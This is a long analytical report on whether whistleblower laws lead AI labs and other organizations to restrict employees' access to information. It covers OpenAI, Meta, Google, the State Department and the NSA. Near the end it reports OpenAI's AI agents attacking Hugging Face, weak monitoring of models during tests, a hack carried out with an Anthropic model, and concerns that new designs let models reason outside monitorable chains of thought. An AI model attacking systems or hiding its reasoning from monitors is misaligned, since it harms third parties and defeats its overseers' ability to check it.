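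OpenAI employees can take safety concerns to the compliance team, anonymously if they prefer. The team consults subject experts and may pass the matter to senior leadership or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It tries to determine whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. An employee who thinks well-informed executives made a reckless choice may therefore learn only that the right people made it with enough information, and may still want to take the concern elsewhere.

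OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes reducing an employee's responsibilities, or "a pattern of intentionally isolating you", in response to a concern they raised. A manager who stopped inviting an employee to meetings because she had reported a concern would break company policy. A rule that removed a whole department's access to evaluation results would not obviously break it, unless an employee could show that the rule was meant to discourage people from raising concerns.

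The policy protects external reports to government bodies. METR, the nonprofit at the center of the October 2026 dismissals, is not a government body, so the policy would not clearly have protected the three researchers' contacts with it, even if their account of events is correct. The case did not involve a report to an authority, and whether it involved a leak is disputed, but it shows that a detailed policy can leave important conversations unprotected.

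AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI had made 13 recommendations and found that the revision at least partly addressed eight of them, though OpenAI said the revision was already under way. AIWI also praises OpenAI for apparently not limiting the anonymous channel to the few employees whom SB 53 covers. But the policy has no appeals process, and it doesn't make clear how independent the compliance team is or whether employees could enforce the policy's promises in court. AIWI concludes that well-informed insiders may avoid the channel, especially for reports about senior leaders or catastrophic risks, which are the reports that matter most here.

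AIWI advises employees to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern. It cites research by Kohn and others, in which more than nine in ten corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower statutes involved people who had reported internally. If most people report internally first, that share would be high even if internal reporting were fairly safe, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. Still, employees who read it will probably be reluctant to use the company hotline.

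Anthropic's published policy is narrower. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), the policy explains how people who work for Anthropic can report suspected noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also describes an alert system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions. The anonymous reporting channel is specifically for violations of the framework, so it offers less to an employee who thinks the framework itself is too weak. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies, according to AIWI.

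Leaks at these companies are weak evidence either way. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes how anonymous insiders at xAI, which had no published policy, gave Business Insider internal documents in July 2025 about a project that asked more than 200 employees to record videos of their faces to train the company's model. The leak is consistent with the idea that people go to journalists when they have no channel they trust, but one case can't establish that. The complaint was also about the use of employees' likenesses, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

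OpenAI's experience fits less well. According to the web page announcing its *Raising Concerns Policy*, the company's anonymous hotline dates to April 2024. Less than two months later, current and former OpenAI employees signed the Right to Warn letter, which asked for a process that went beyond a company hotline. The signers leaked nothing in this public letter, but it shows that opening a channel doesn't by itself keep a dispute inside the company.

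### Evidence from corporate hotlines

The best data on internal reporting come from outside AI. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzes nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies, using records from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines for other firms. About 55% concerned human resources, such as harassment and discrimination, and 8% concerned workplace safety. Only 0.7% were about accounting, although Congress had required the hotlines for accounting problems.

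Stubben and Welch found that companies with more hotline reports later faced fewer and smaller fines and material lawsuits. This supports the idea that reports help managers fix problems early. If more reports simply meant more problems, these companies should have faced more lawsuits and fines.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018) summarizes an earlier draft, in which a one-standard-deviation increase in hotline use was associated with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% lower total settlements in the following year. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%. The relationship may not be causal, since good management could account for both heavier hotline use and fewer lawsuits. In the same draft, companies with weaker governance were less likely to use their hotlines actively.

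The result most relevant to the claim about leaks comes from the authors' summary, which reports no evidence that companies with active hotlines have more external reports to regulators. That might reassure an executive, since encouraging people to speak up internally doesn't seem to send them to the government. But the summary doesn't support the claim that hotlines replace external reports, which would require companies with active hotlines to have fewer of them. JD Supra's *Advantages of a Whistleblower Hotline*, based on an interview with Welch, does list fewer reports to regulators among the findings, but the authors' own summary is the safer guide. Neither account measures leaks to the press, which would worry a lab most.

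Another finding in the 2020 paper suggests that employees choose between channels. After the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 introduced payments for external whistleblowers, accounting reports became a smaller share of internal reports, perhaps because some employees took their evidence to the Securities and Exchange Commission instead. This is weak evidence, because the share could also have fallen if other kinds of reports increased. It also concerns employees moving from an internal channel to a regulator that paid them, whereas the argument depends on employees moving from the press to a regulator or board that usually pays nothing.

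It would help if labs published statistics on how often employees use internal channels and what happens to their reports, as Koch wants. He calls this "Level 2 transparency", and at the end of 2025 OpenAI had not committed to it. Even with such figures, a lab would struggle to know how many leaks its channel had prevented, because prevented leaks can't be observed. One employee can also do serious damage by leaking, even if hundreds of colleagues act in good faith. A cautious manager may therefore keep access narrow after most employees have come to trust the channel.

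Some companies may not want the channels. Koch told Transformer that an AI company he declined to name sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies.

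## Do organizations cut staff access after insiders speak out?

Facebook, Google, the State Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) all restricted internal access after insiders exposed information their leaders wanted to keep quiet. These cases support one step in the objection to warning rights, that organizations respond to disclosures by letting fewer people see information. They are weaker evidence about the effects of legal protection, because most of these insiders leaked to journalists or WikiLeaks.

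### Facebook after Frances Haugen

Facebook (renamed Meta in October 2021) is the closest match to an AI lab covered by a whistleblower law. The leaked information concerned harm to the public, much of it came from the company's own research, and the insider who leaked it had also gone to a regulator.

Staff at Facebook could see an unusual amount of the company's work. "Be Open" was one of its values, and employees discussed their work in groups on Workplace, an internal version of Facebook. *Meta goes into lockdown* (Heath, 2021) describes a newcomer to the hardware division who was amazed to find detailed plans for unannounced products he had no part in.

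Frances Haugen was a product manager in Integrity, the part of Facebook responsible for making the network safer. She left in 2021 with thousands of internal documents, including research on how Instagram could harm young people. According to Fox Business' *Facebook restricts employee access to some internal discussion groups*, she shared some of them with Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), from which she also sought whistleblower protection. She also gave documents to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing its stories in September 2021. Her report to the SEC was probably a protected disclosure, but giving documents to the newspaper probably counts as a leak.

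On October 12, a week after Haugen testified to the Senate, Facebook told staff that it would restrict who could read groups on subjects such as platform safety and election integrity. It began removing members whose work was unrelated to safety and security, according to TechSpot's *Facebook just leaked its plans to stem its steady stream of leaks* (2021). A new system called the Integrity Umbrella let the roughly 6,000 people in Integrity, plus some in related departments, join the closed groups automatically. Everyone else, the great majority of the company's more than 68,000 employees, had to request access and give a specific reason.

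The new system would not have stopped Haugen because, as several employees pointed out, she worked in Integrity when she collected the documents and would have been on the list. Facebook shut out many people who might have come across a problem by chance but kept access for most of those best able to recognize one. The number of employees who could see and understand a given danger therefore probably fell by much less than the total number who lost access.

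Research also began to circulate less freely among those who remained. Heath reports that senior leaders asked for a second review of Integrity research before anyone shared it, even in private groups, and that some projects now needed clearance from more managers before starting. At an internal research summit that November, ten of the 70 already approved talks went through a stricter review for leak risk. The company dropped two talks, one of them about how researchers can cope with constant bad press.

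Facebook gave more than one explanation for making internal forums private. The engineering director who announced the change told staff that leaks from Integrity had increased in recent months and that outsiders often took them out of context. But a spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had been planning the change for months (Smith, 2021, *Facebook makes internal forums private amid leaking scandal*). Andrew Bosworth, a senior executive, wrote to staff on October 20 that "serendipitous discovery of information internally is not the value for us it once was". He attributed this mainly to the company's size and denied that he was responding to a specific leak, though he also wrote that the company had lost some of its former good faith.

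These explanations are compatible. Facebook had quadrupled its workforce since the end of 2016, and other insiders had spoken out before Haugen. One of them, Sophie Zhang, had passed documents to a US law enforcement agency. The company may well have already had a plan to restrict access. But it announced the change a week after Haugen's testimony and blamed leaks, which is good evidence that the leaks at least sped up the plan. Heath reaches the same conclusion.

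### Legal control of research at Meta

*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), Senate subcommittee testimony by a researcher who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, describes a more serious change. By Sattizahn's account, Meta responded to Haugen's disclosures with new procedures for controlling research. Researchers who studied safety or young users needed a lawyer's approval for their plans, data and reports at every stage. The company restricted their topics, questions and methods, softened or deleted findings, and destroyed some recordings and notes. It also isolated research it considered risky, so that the researchers could not easily share their findings with colleagues.

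Besides cutting access, a company can stop its staff from collecting some information at all. Sattizahn's first studies of virtual reality found that harm in virtual reality had caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. He says Meta then removed the questions about psychological and emotional harm from his research because it considered the answers too risky to know. This is what one would expect from Arlen's argument about corporate liability.

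Other researchers made claims similar to Sattizahn's. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports that six researchers alleged that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed sensitive research after Congress began scrutinizing Meta in 2021. One of them, Cayce Savage, led research on young people's safety in virtual reality. In *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025), she told the senators that Meta was not interested in listening to its users or putting their safety first.

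Meta spokesperson Dani Lever rejected the allegations, saying the researchers had picked their examples to fit a false narrative. She said the company had approved nearly 180 Reality Labs studies on social issues, including the safety and well-being of young people. If that figure is right, Meta did not end such research. But the number of approved studies doesn't show what lawyers removed from them or who could read the results, which are the researchers' main complaints.

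The closed groups and the legal reviews probably had somewhat different causes. When Facebook closed its groups, it complained of leaks and bad publicity, and its public statement did not mention Haugen's report to the SEC. A lab whose employees report only to a regulator, in confidence, would have less reason to close its groups. But if fear of evidence was behind the legal reviews, as the researchers allege, a protected disclosure could prompt the same response as a leak, because lawyers have to worry about what a study might prove to Congress, regulators and courts as well as to newspapers.

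The restrictions did not keep Meta's researchers from speaking out. Four years after Haugen's disclosures, six current and former employees still knew enough about harm to young users to take their concerns to Congress. It is impossible to tell how many other employees would have joined them with access to the research.

### Google before and after Dragonfly

Google's engineers could once read nearly all of the company's internal documents, apart from sensitive material such as user data. *With Transparency Declining at Google, Internal Conflict Is on the Rise* (Gallagher and Bergen, 2019) traces this practice to open-source software, whose developers publish their code so that anyone can improve it. A programmer working on search could borrow code from Google Maps or read another team's project evaluations. Employees who objected to the company's military and Chinese projects used this access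 to investigate them, which some of the employees called "internal journalism".

Dragonfly, Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, was unusually secret for the company from the start. The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) relies on four people who worked on the project, including Yonatan Zunger, the engineer in charge of its privacy review. Executives told only a few hundred of Google's 88,000 employees about it. They kept teams within the project apart, took no notes at some high-level meetings, and warned some staff that they could lose their jobs if they discussed it with colleagues outside the project.

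Zunger warned executives early in 2017 that Chinese users could be interrogated or detained for their searches. According to the four sources, Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, and other executives then shut privacy and security staff out of key meetings. Zunger's team wrote a report of more than a dozen pages on the dangers. Senior leaders met to discuss the project in June 2017, but nobody told Zunger or the security team about the meeting.

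Google (2018) denied that it had bypassed these teams. It called the project exploratory, said it had consulted many privacy and security engineers, and described privacy reviews as non-negotiable. It added that a product gets its full, final review before launch and that Dragonfly had never reached that stage. Google's statement and Zunger's account are partly compatible, since executives can consult engineers and still keep them out of important meetings.

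Most of this secrecy came before any leak. The Intercept revealed Dragonfly in August 2018, about 18 months after the first meetings that Zunger describes. At the time of those meetings, nobody had leaked the plan or reported it to an authority, so executives cannot have been punishing an earlier disclosure. One employee who knew the project said that leaders' "biggest fear was that internal opposition would slow our operations". Leaders restricted access because they expected objections, and they shut out the reviewers after the reviewers had begun to object internally.

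The leak led to further restrictions. Within about two days, managers had cut off access to documents about the project and were restoring it one document at a time, according to The Intercept's *Google Struggles to Contain Employee Uproar Over China Censorship Plans* (2018). Even in 2019, managers conducted performance reviews for Dragonfly staff in secret. Two sources told The Intercept (2019) that executives probably feared Google's usual, more open process would let other employees examine the project.

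### Google's need-to-know rules

Company-wide restrictions are harder to date. In May 2019 Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, emailed all staff a warning that they could be fired for opening "need to know" documents without permission. The policy dated from 2007, and Google had updated it in October 2018, two months after the Dragonfly leak, without emailing employees about the change. According to BuzzFeed News' *Google Exec's Internal Email On Its Data Leak Policy Has Rattled Employees*, the documents weren't necessarily labeled, so an employee could break the rule without knowing it. Walker later said the company typically fired people only for intentional violations that had led to data leaks, risks to users' privacy or harm to coworkers.

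By then Google had been arguing with its staff for more than a year. Employees had campaigned against Project Maven, which developed AI for military drones, and about 20,000 had walked out over the company's treatment of executives accused of sexual harassment. One employee told BuzzFeed News that both campaigns would have been much harder under the stricter rules.

Google's explanation had little to do with dissent. In November 2019, Walker wrote that a company of more than 100,000 people could no longer give everyone full context on everything. A spokeswoman added that Google had to protect customers' information and was not limiting anyone's ability to raise concerns. Gallagher and Bergen partly agree, because Google's growing cloud business had to persuade clients that it could keep their secrets. But they also report that the protests led to new restrictions, as executives tried to take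 away tools they thought activists were using in bad faith. Google would probably have restricted staff access somewhat even if no employees had protested.

Google also dismissed four engineers that month. In a memo reproduced in the South China Morning Post's *Google fires four employees, including staffer tied to protests*, it accused them of systematically searching for other people's work and said it had not dismissed anyone simply for looking at documents as part of their normal work. One of the four, Rebecca Rivers, said she had searched for the abbreviations for Customs and Border Protection and Google's cloud service on an internal site open to all staff.

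After the dismissals, some employees told Gallagher and Bergen that they were afraid to click on other teams' documents in case the company later disciplined them. Google called the fear unfounded. Such fear can keep employees from learning about a danger, as well as from reporting it, even if their formal permissions stay the same.

American labor law offered a possible remedy. In December 2020 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces employees' rights to organize, accused Google of adopting unlawful rules on access to documents and meeting rooms in order to deter organizing. Google said it was confident that it had acted legally, according to *Google violated U.S. labor laws in clampdown on worker organizing, regulator says* (Dave, 2020). The complaint also challenged a rule against opening colleagues' calendars without a business purpose, according to passages reproduced by the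 World Socialist Web Site (2020). The complaint was only an accusation, but it shows that a regulator can challenge a restriction on access because of the employer's motive. SB 53 has no such test of motive. Labor law mainly protects employees who act together over their working conditions, however, so it might not help one researcher who wants to report a dangerous model.

### The State Department and WikiLeaks

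Before 2010, the State Department posted many of its diplomatic cables to a database that other agencies could open through SIPRNet, a classified Defense Department network. The arrangement was a response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, which investigators thought the government might have prevented if its agencies had shared what they knew. A former intelligence official estimated that 500,000 to 600,000 people had access to SIPRNet, according to eWeek. Chelsea Manning, an Army private, copied about 250,000 cables and leaked them to WikiLeaks.

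The State Department disconnected the database from SIPRNet in late November 2010, around the time WikiLeaks began publishing the cables. Patrick Kennedy, the department's under secretary for management, had recommended the step and the White House approved it, according to Time's *State Pulls the Plug On SIPRNet*. A spokesman called the measure temporary (AFP, *US State Dept limits military access to its database*, 2010), but it was still in force more than three months later.

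The timing suggests that the State Department cut access more because of the publication than because of the breach. WikiLeaks had released Defense Department material in July 2010, and by August the State Department believed that its own cables might follow. Kennedy told the Senate in written testimony, *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2011), that the department assessed the damage that summer and told its ambassadors to familiarize themselves with the contents of the database. He reports no cut in access until November, when WikiLeaks and the press announced that they would publish the cables.

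Far fewer people could now browse the cables, but the department still shared them. It kept the database on a more restricted intelligence network and continued to send cables automatically to more than 65 agencies. Kennedy also told the Senate that SIPRNet had carried only a small part of the traffic. The department posted 250,000 cables there and sent 2.4 million through other systems during the same period, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Agencies Boost Surveillance of Classified Networks* (2011). People who needed a cable for their work could probably still get it, though soldiers could no longer look through the cables out of curiosity.

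The department was also considering partial access. Kennedy described a database where cleared staff could search for cables and see the subject lines but not the full text, then request the cables they needed through their own agency. An AI lab could do something similar with evaluation reports, so employees would at least know a test had taken place.

Some senators feared that the government would overreact. *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2012) records a hearing at which the chairman, Joseph Lieberman, objected to "putting an axe to a problem that requires a scalpel". Susan Collins, the committee's senior Republican, preferred better monitoring, noting that her credit card company could spot an unusual charge almost at once while the military had missed more than a quarter of a million downloads. She was also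 interested in limiting access by job and topic, with a supervisor's approval for anything else, which is close to compartmentalization. An AI lab might have no equivalent of the September 11 attacks to remind it of the harm secrecy can do, and no committee pressing it to keep sharing information.

### The NSA after Snowden

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the NSA, gave journalists a large number of secret documents in 2013. This was also a leak, because American whistleblower law does not protect people who give classified documents to the press. Within weeks, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that he would introduce a "two-person rule" that would stop system administrators from doing certain sensitive tasks alone. That August, he said the agency planned to cut its system administrators by about 90%, largely by automating their work. The agency said its automation plans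 predated Snowden's leak, although it had since sped them up.

These announcements overstate how much changed. In a 2016 report, the Defense Department's inspector general found that the NSA had not effectively reduced the number of users with privileged access. The measures also applied to people who could copy large amounts of data, not to analysts who read reports for their work. An AI lab that did the same would make it harder for staff to take large numbers of files, but its safety researchers would still know as much about their test results.

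### Studies of whistleblower laws

Case histories can't show what would have happened without the disclosure, so it would help to compare many companies before and after a whistleblower law. Researchers have made such comparisons, but mostly to test whether the laws reduce fraud or change reporting. Stubben and Welch, for example, counted hotline reports, fines and lawsuits. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, found that the likelihood of fraud fell at companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards, relative to companies already exposed under state laws. Jaron Wilde (2017) found that companies misreported their finances less after an employee made a complaint against them. None of these studies measured how many employees could see the evidence.

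Their results therefore fit either side of the argument. Fraud may have fallen because managers behaved better when they expected employees to report them. If researchers count only the fraud that comes to light, a company that hid the evidence from its staff could also appear to have improved. A direct test would need records of access, such as the number of people who could open an audit file before and after the law took effect. Companies have these records but little reason to give them to economists.

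Tip numbers offer indirect evidence that most companies didn't respond to Dodd-Frank's whistleblower rewards by hiding misconduct from their staff. If they had, tips might have fallen sharply. Instead, the law firm Debevoise (2024) notes that the SEC received more than 18,000 tips in the 2023 fiscal year, 13 years after the rewards were introduced and about 50% more than the year before. The increase doesn't rule out some loss of access, because higher rewards and greater publicity could have produced more tips from fewer informed employees, and people outside a company can also send tips.

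### What lawyers tell employers

For companies that expect employees to report them over AI, Debevoise's article recommends training managers in whistleblower law, checking that confidentiality agreements don't impede reports to the SEC, answering complaints promptly and protecting anonymous reporters. The firm does not suggest letting fewer people see sensitive results. It even advises companies to consider sharing more about the costs, risks and business reasons behind a decision with an employee who complains, since she may have a valid concern but lack the wider context.

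Debevoise mentions access once, when it urges companies to consider consulting a lawyer before they cut off a complainant's access to their systems. The firm warns that doing so could count as an adverse action against the employee and lead to a retaliation claim. This warning, like OpenAI's ban on retaliation, applies less clearly to a restriction on a whole department.

This is modest evidence against the objection. It comes from one firm's article, published in 2024, before California enacted SB 53. A law firm would also be unlikely to advise clients publicly to keep evidence from their employees, even if it sometimes did so privately. At Meta, according to the former researchers, lawyers controlled what researchers could study and write down.

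### Publicity or legal protection?

All four organizations narrowed access in some form, but these cases can't show how common that is, because journalists write about companies that close their discussion groups after a scandal and seldom about companies that leave them open. The four also differed in how much they restricted. Facebook closed whole subjects to most of its staff, while the State Department removed one route to documents that it still shared in other ways.

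Publicity is the better explanation for the fast restrictions. Google locked its Dragonfly documents within days of a news story, and the State Department acted when WikiLeaks was about to publish, although the department had suspected for months that its cables were at risk. None of the four cases shows an organization restricting access after a report to a regulator that stayed confidential. This is weak evidence that such reports don't lead to restrictions, because an organization may never learn of one, and if it quietly reacted, the public would be unlikely to hear about it.

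Facebook is the only case in which legal protection could have prompted the restrictions, and its effect can't be separated from that of the publicity because Haugen's SEC filing and her leak to the Wall Street Journal drew on the same documents. Separating the two effects would require a company that was the subject of a protected report but received no press coverage, or one that changed its access rules when a whistleblower law took effect, before any employee had used it.

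Dragonfly shows that an organization can restrict access before outsiders hear anything, just because its leaders expect opposition. According to the objection, labs that expect warnings would do the same. But Google's executives worried that employees might slow the project from within, even though no new law protected those employees.

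## What has driven access restrictions at AI labs

OpenAI has restricted what its staff can see and discuss in several steps since 2023. Fear of spies and competitors best explains most of those steps, and a suspected leak best explains the dismissals of October 2026. Warning rights don't best explain any step, but they could have contributed to some, since employees began to demand them while the company was tightening its security. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own statements and from unnamed employees who spoke to journalists. It could understate the role of warning rights, because a company that restricted access to prevent warnings would be unlikely to admit it.

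### The 2023 intrusion and Aschenbrenner's memo

Early in 2023 an outsider broke into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*, reports that the intruder copied details about the design of the company's technology but didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. Reuters, in a November 2026 story carried by NDTV, adds that some of the details concerned GPT-4. OpenAI responded that the intruder had seen only company-wide channels on Slack, a workplace chat service.

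OpenAI executives told staff about the intrusion at a meeting in April 2023 and informed the board. They did not disclose it publicly because the intruder had taken no customer data, and they did not report it to the police because they saw no link to a foreign government. The intrusion gave OpenAI a good reason, unrelated to whistleblowing, to restrict what staff could see, because anyone who breaks into a channel open to all employees can read everything posted there.

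Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, thought the company was taking too little notice. He wrote an internal memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", arguing that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After the intrusion, he shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024.

Aschenbrenner said on a podcast that OpenAI had dismissed him after he raised his security concerns with the board. OpenAI denied that the two were connected and disputed his description of its security. Fortune (2024), citing the technology news site The Information, reported that OpenAI had accused him of leaking information to journalists. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal.

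If that document contained confidential material, sharing it was a leak. The memo was a warning to the company's own directors, and the law probably didn't protect it either. No AI whistleblower statute existed then, and California's general statute covers lawbreaking, but weak security isn't necessarily illegal. So the case may be retaliation or ordinary discipline, but it doesn't show how a lab responds to a protected disclosure.

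Aschenbrenner was also asking OpenAI to guard its secrets more closely. If the company later followed his advice, his warning led to less access because it recommended tighter security. That differs from the objection to warning rights, which is that a company will hide information because it fears the next warning.

By January 2024, OpenAI was recruiting insider-risk investigators to work discreetly with its legal and personnel departments and help introduce controls against data loss, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI now hires investigators to crack down on leakers from inside*. The article connects the job to earlier press leaks about OpenAI's progress. OpenAI was therefore preparing to catch leakers before its employees publicly asked for a right to warn.

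### The tent around o1

Information tenting is the clearest case of compartmentalization at OpenAI. The public learned of it from a Financial Times report in July 2025, but the best-known example dates from 2024, when OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, under the code name Strawberry. Employees on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

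The rule applied even to conversations in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. One person told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." Some staff found it almost impossible to work that way, and OpenAI later refined the system but kept the principle.

Competition is the most likely motive. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. This made o1 better at mathematics and programming than its predecessors. Other companies then widely adopted the technique, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had its own reasoning model by January 2025. A lab with a lead that short would want to hide the design even if it trusted every employee's judgment about safety.

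The scope of the restriction also fits a motive of keeping information from competitors. A company worried mainly about warnings would probably restrict alarming test results first and could leave the rest of the project open. OpenAI closed the whole project, but this may have had a similar effect on warnings, since staff without access who couldn't discuss o1's design presumably couldn't see its safety test results either. Restrictions aimed at competitors can therefore reduce the number of informed employees as much as restrictions meant to prevent warnings.

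### The tightening reported in July 2025

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently introduced stricter controls on sensitive information and more thorough staff vetting. According to OODA Loop's summary, *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, the company had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up the work after DeepSeek released its model in January 2025. One person close to the security team said the episode had made OpenAI "much more rigorous". Maginative and The Decoder also describe fingerprint scanners and a rule that keeps internal systems offline unless someone approves a connection.

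Competition from DeepSeek explains some of these measures much better than others. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. Anyone who can use a public chatbot can collect its answers, so vetting staff and closing off projects don't do much to prevent distillation, and OpenAI added separate measures against it. DeepSeek's success probably affected staff access by causing general alarm, because it showed how fast a competitor could catch up and how little that competitor might still need to steal.

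Evidence of an insider threat was stronger elsewhere. In March 2024 federal agents arrested a former Google employee on charges of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology to benefit China, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. American officials also warned technology companies during 2024 that foreign adversaries were trying harder to get their data. OpenAI told reporters that its changes were part of a broader investment in security and were not a response to any specific incident. That is compatible with the DeepSeek account, since a program that started in 2024 could have sped up in 2025.

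SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) likewise describes the changes as protection against corporate espionage. None of these summaries of the Financial Times report mentions whistleblowers. But the demand for warning rights grew over the same period, so the timing doesn't show whether the restrictions were a response to fears of espionage, to that demand, or to both.

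| Year | Security, competition and leaks | Warning rights |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Intrusion into OpenAI's Slack; Aschenbrenner's memo | No law or public campaign specific to AI labs |
| 2024 | OpenAI's recruitment of insider-threat investigators; arrest of the former Google employee; Aschenbrenner's dismissal; the tent around o1 | Dispute over OpenAI's exit terms; the Right to Warn letter; OpenAI's first published whistleblowing policy |
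| 2025 | DeepSeek's reasoning model; stricter controls and vetting at OpenAI | The AI Whistleblower Protection Act introduced in Congress; SB 53 enacted in California |

Almost every restriction came shortly after or during some event that could be used to blame warning rights, so timing alone is weak evidence that they were the cause. Accounts of the o1 tent don't give the month it began, so it is unclear whether it came before or after the Right to Warn letter of June 2024.

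The measures' effects are better evidence of why labs adopted them than their dates are. Taking systems offline and putting scanners on doors makes it harder to steal model weights, but neither stops an employee from describing a frightening test result to a regulator from memory. Vetting is more ambiguous because a company could use it to reject candidates who seem likely to speak out, but the reports connect it only to spying. Espionage and competition are enough to explain the 2025 changes without warning rights, though a manager may also have had the letter in mind.

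### How open OpenAI remained

Warning rights do not appear to have led OpenAI to confine staff to seeing their own projects by late 2026, when the Right to Warn letter was more than two years old and SB 53 had been in force for ten months. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anybody who could access its code could see the details underlying many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The company kept most of its code in a single repository, and in the past it had also kept much of its research documentation on Slack and the code-hosting service GitHub.

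OpenAI replied that it holds much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights or the critical details of its models. One of the sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI seems to have tightly restricted access to a few valuable projects while leaving much ordinary engineering work open to staff.

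This is good evidence that the company hasn't restricted staff access generally, but weaker evidence about access to safety information. An engineer who reads another team's code might notice that somebody has switched off a monitoring tool, but she wouldn't necessarily find the results of a bioweapons evaluation there. The Reuters story doesn't cover who can read evaluation reports.

Will DePue, who resigned as an OpenAI researcher in April 2026, wrote that the company stayed open because AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against the country's greatest adversaries. If he is right, they would be unlikely to slow down much to prevent an occasional report to California's Attorney General. As with the cartel comparison, though, this gives much more reason to expect continued access to code than to safety findings.

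Employees did learn of at least one serious problem. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to a New York Times story that DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, the executives replied that the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time, and they added no safeguards. OpenAI responded to the story by saying that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

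Those emails may be the closest thing to a protected disclosure in OpenAI's recent history. SB 53 also protects some reports to a superior, so it could have covered the emails if the two employees who wrote them were safety staff, sent them after January 1, 2026, and described a danger grave enough to meet the statute's definition. Showing the emails to a newspaper was a separate act and probably a leak. The published story describes executives ignoring the warning and mentions no cut in anyone's access. This is weak evidence that warnings don't lead to restrictions, because it is a single case and executives who think a warning unimportant have no reason to hide later results from staff.

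OpenAI expanded its security effort again that August, when a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work, according to one of the people who spoke to Reuters. The Hugging Face attack had already embarrassed the company, as had a break-in in July, when researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to get into several OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the shared repository. The repository was so dense and complicated that it may once have deterred intruders, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. This makes wide internal access more dangerous than it was in 2023, regardless of whistleblower law.

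### The Astra story and the leak investigation

The dismissals of October 2026 grew out of a disagreement about how far people should be able to follow a model's reasoning. A reasoning model writes down steps before it answers, called its "chain of thought", and people can read them for signs that the model intends to do something it shouldn't. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak led a 2025 paper, co-authored by Jasmine Wang and others, that urged companies to preserve this ability. By 2026, all three were working on safety at OpenAI. They worried that new model designs might make models more capable but let them do more of their thinking without writing it down.

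The Wall Street Journal's account, published in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes two sets of contacts with outsiders. The first concerned these designs. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid them. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and removed company secrets before sharing it with Greenblatt, whom OpenAI had authorized him to consult.

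The other contacts arose from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI had brought in METR. Mia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, wanted to keep outsiders from viewing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI had assigned Korbak to work with METR, and he argued that METR wouldn't get enough access. METR then contracted Greenblatt to help analyze the agents' logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal.

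On September 1, The Information claimed in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he too worried about a race to build models that nobody could monitor.

Within weeks, OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak. Security officers called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of the three had set messages on their phones to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The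 Information, and the researchers deny sharing any outside the company.

### The researchers' letter and OpenAI's reply

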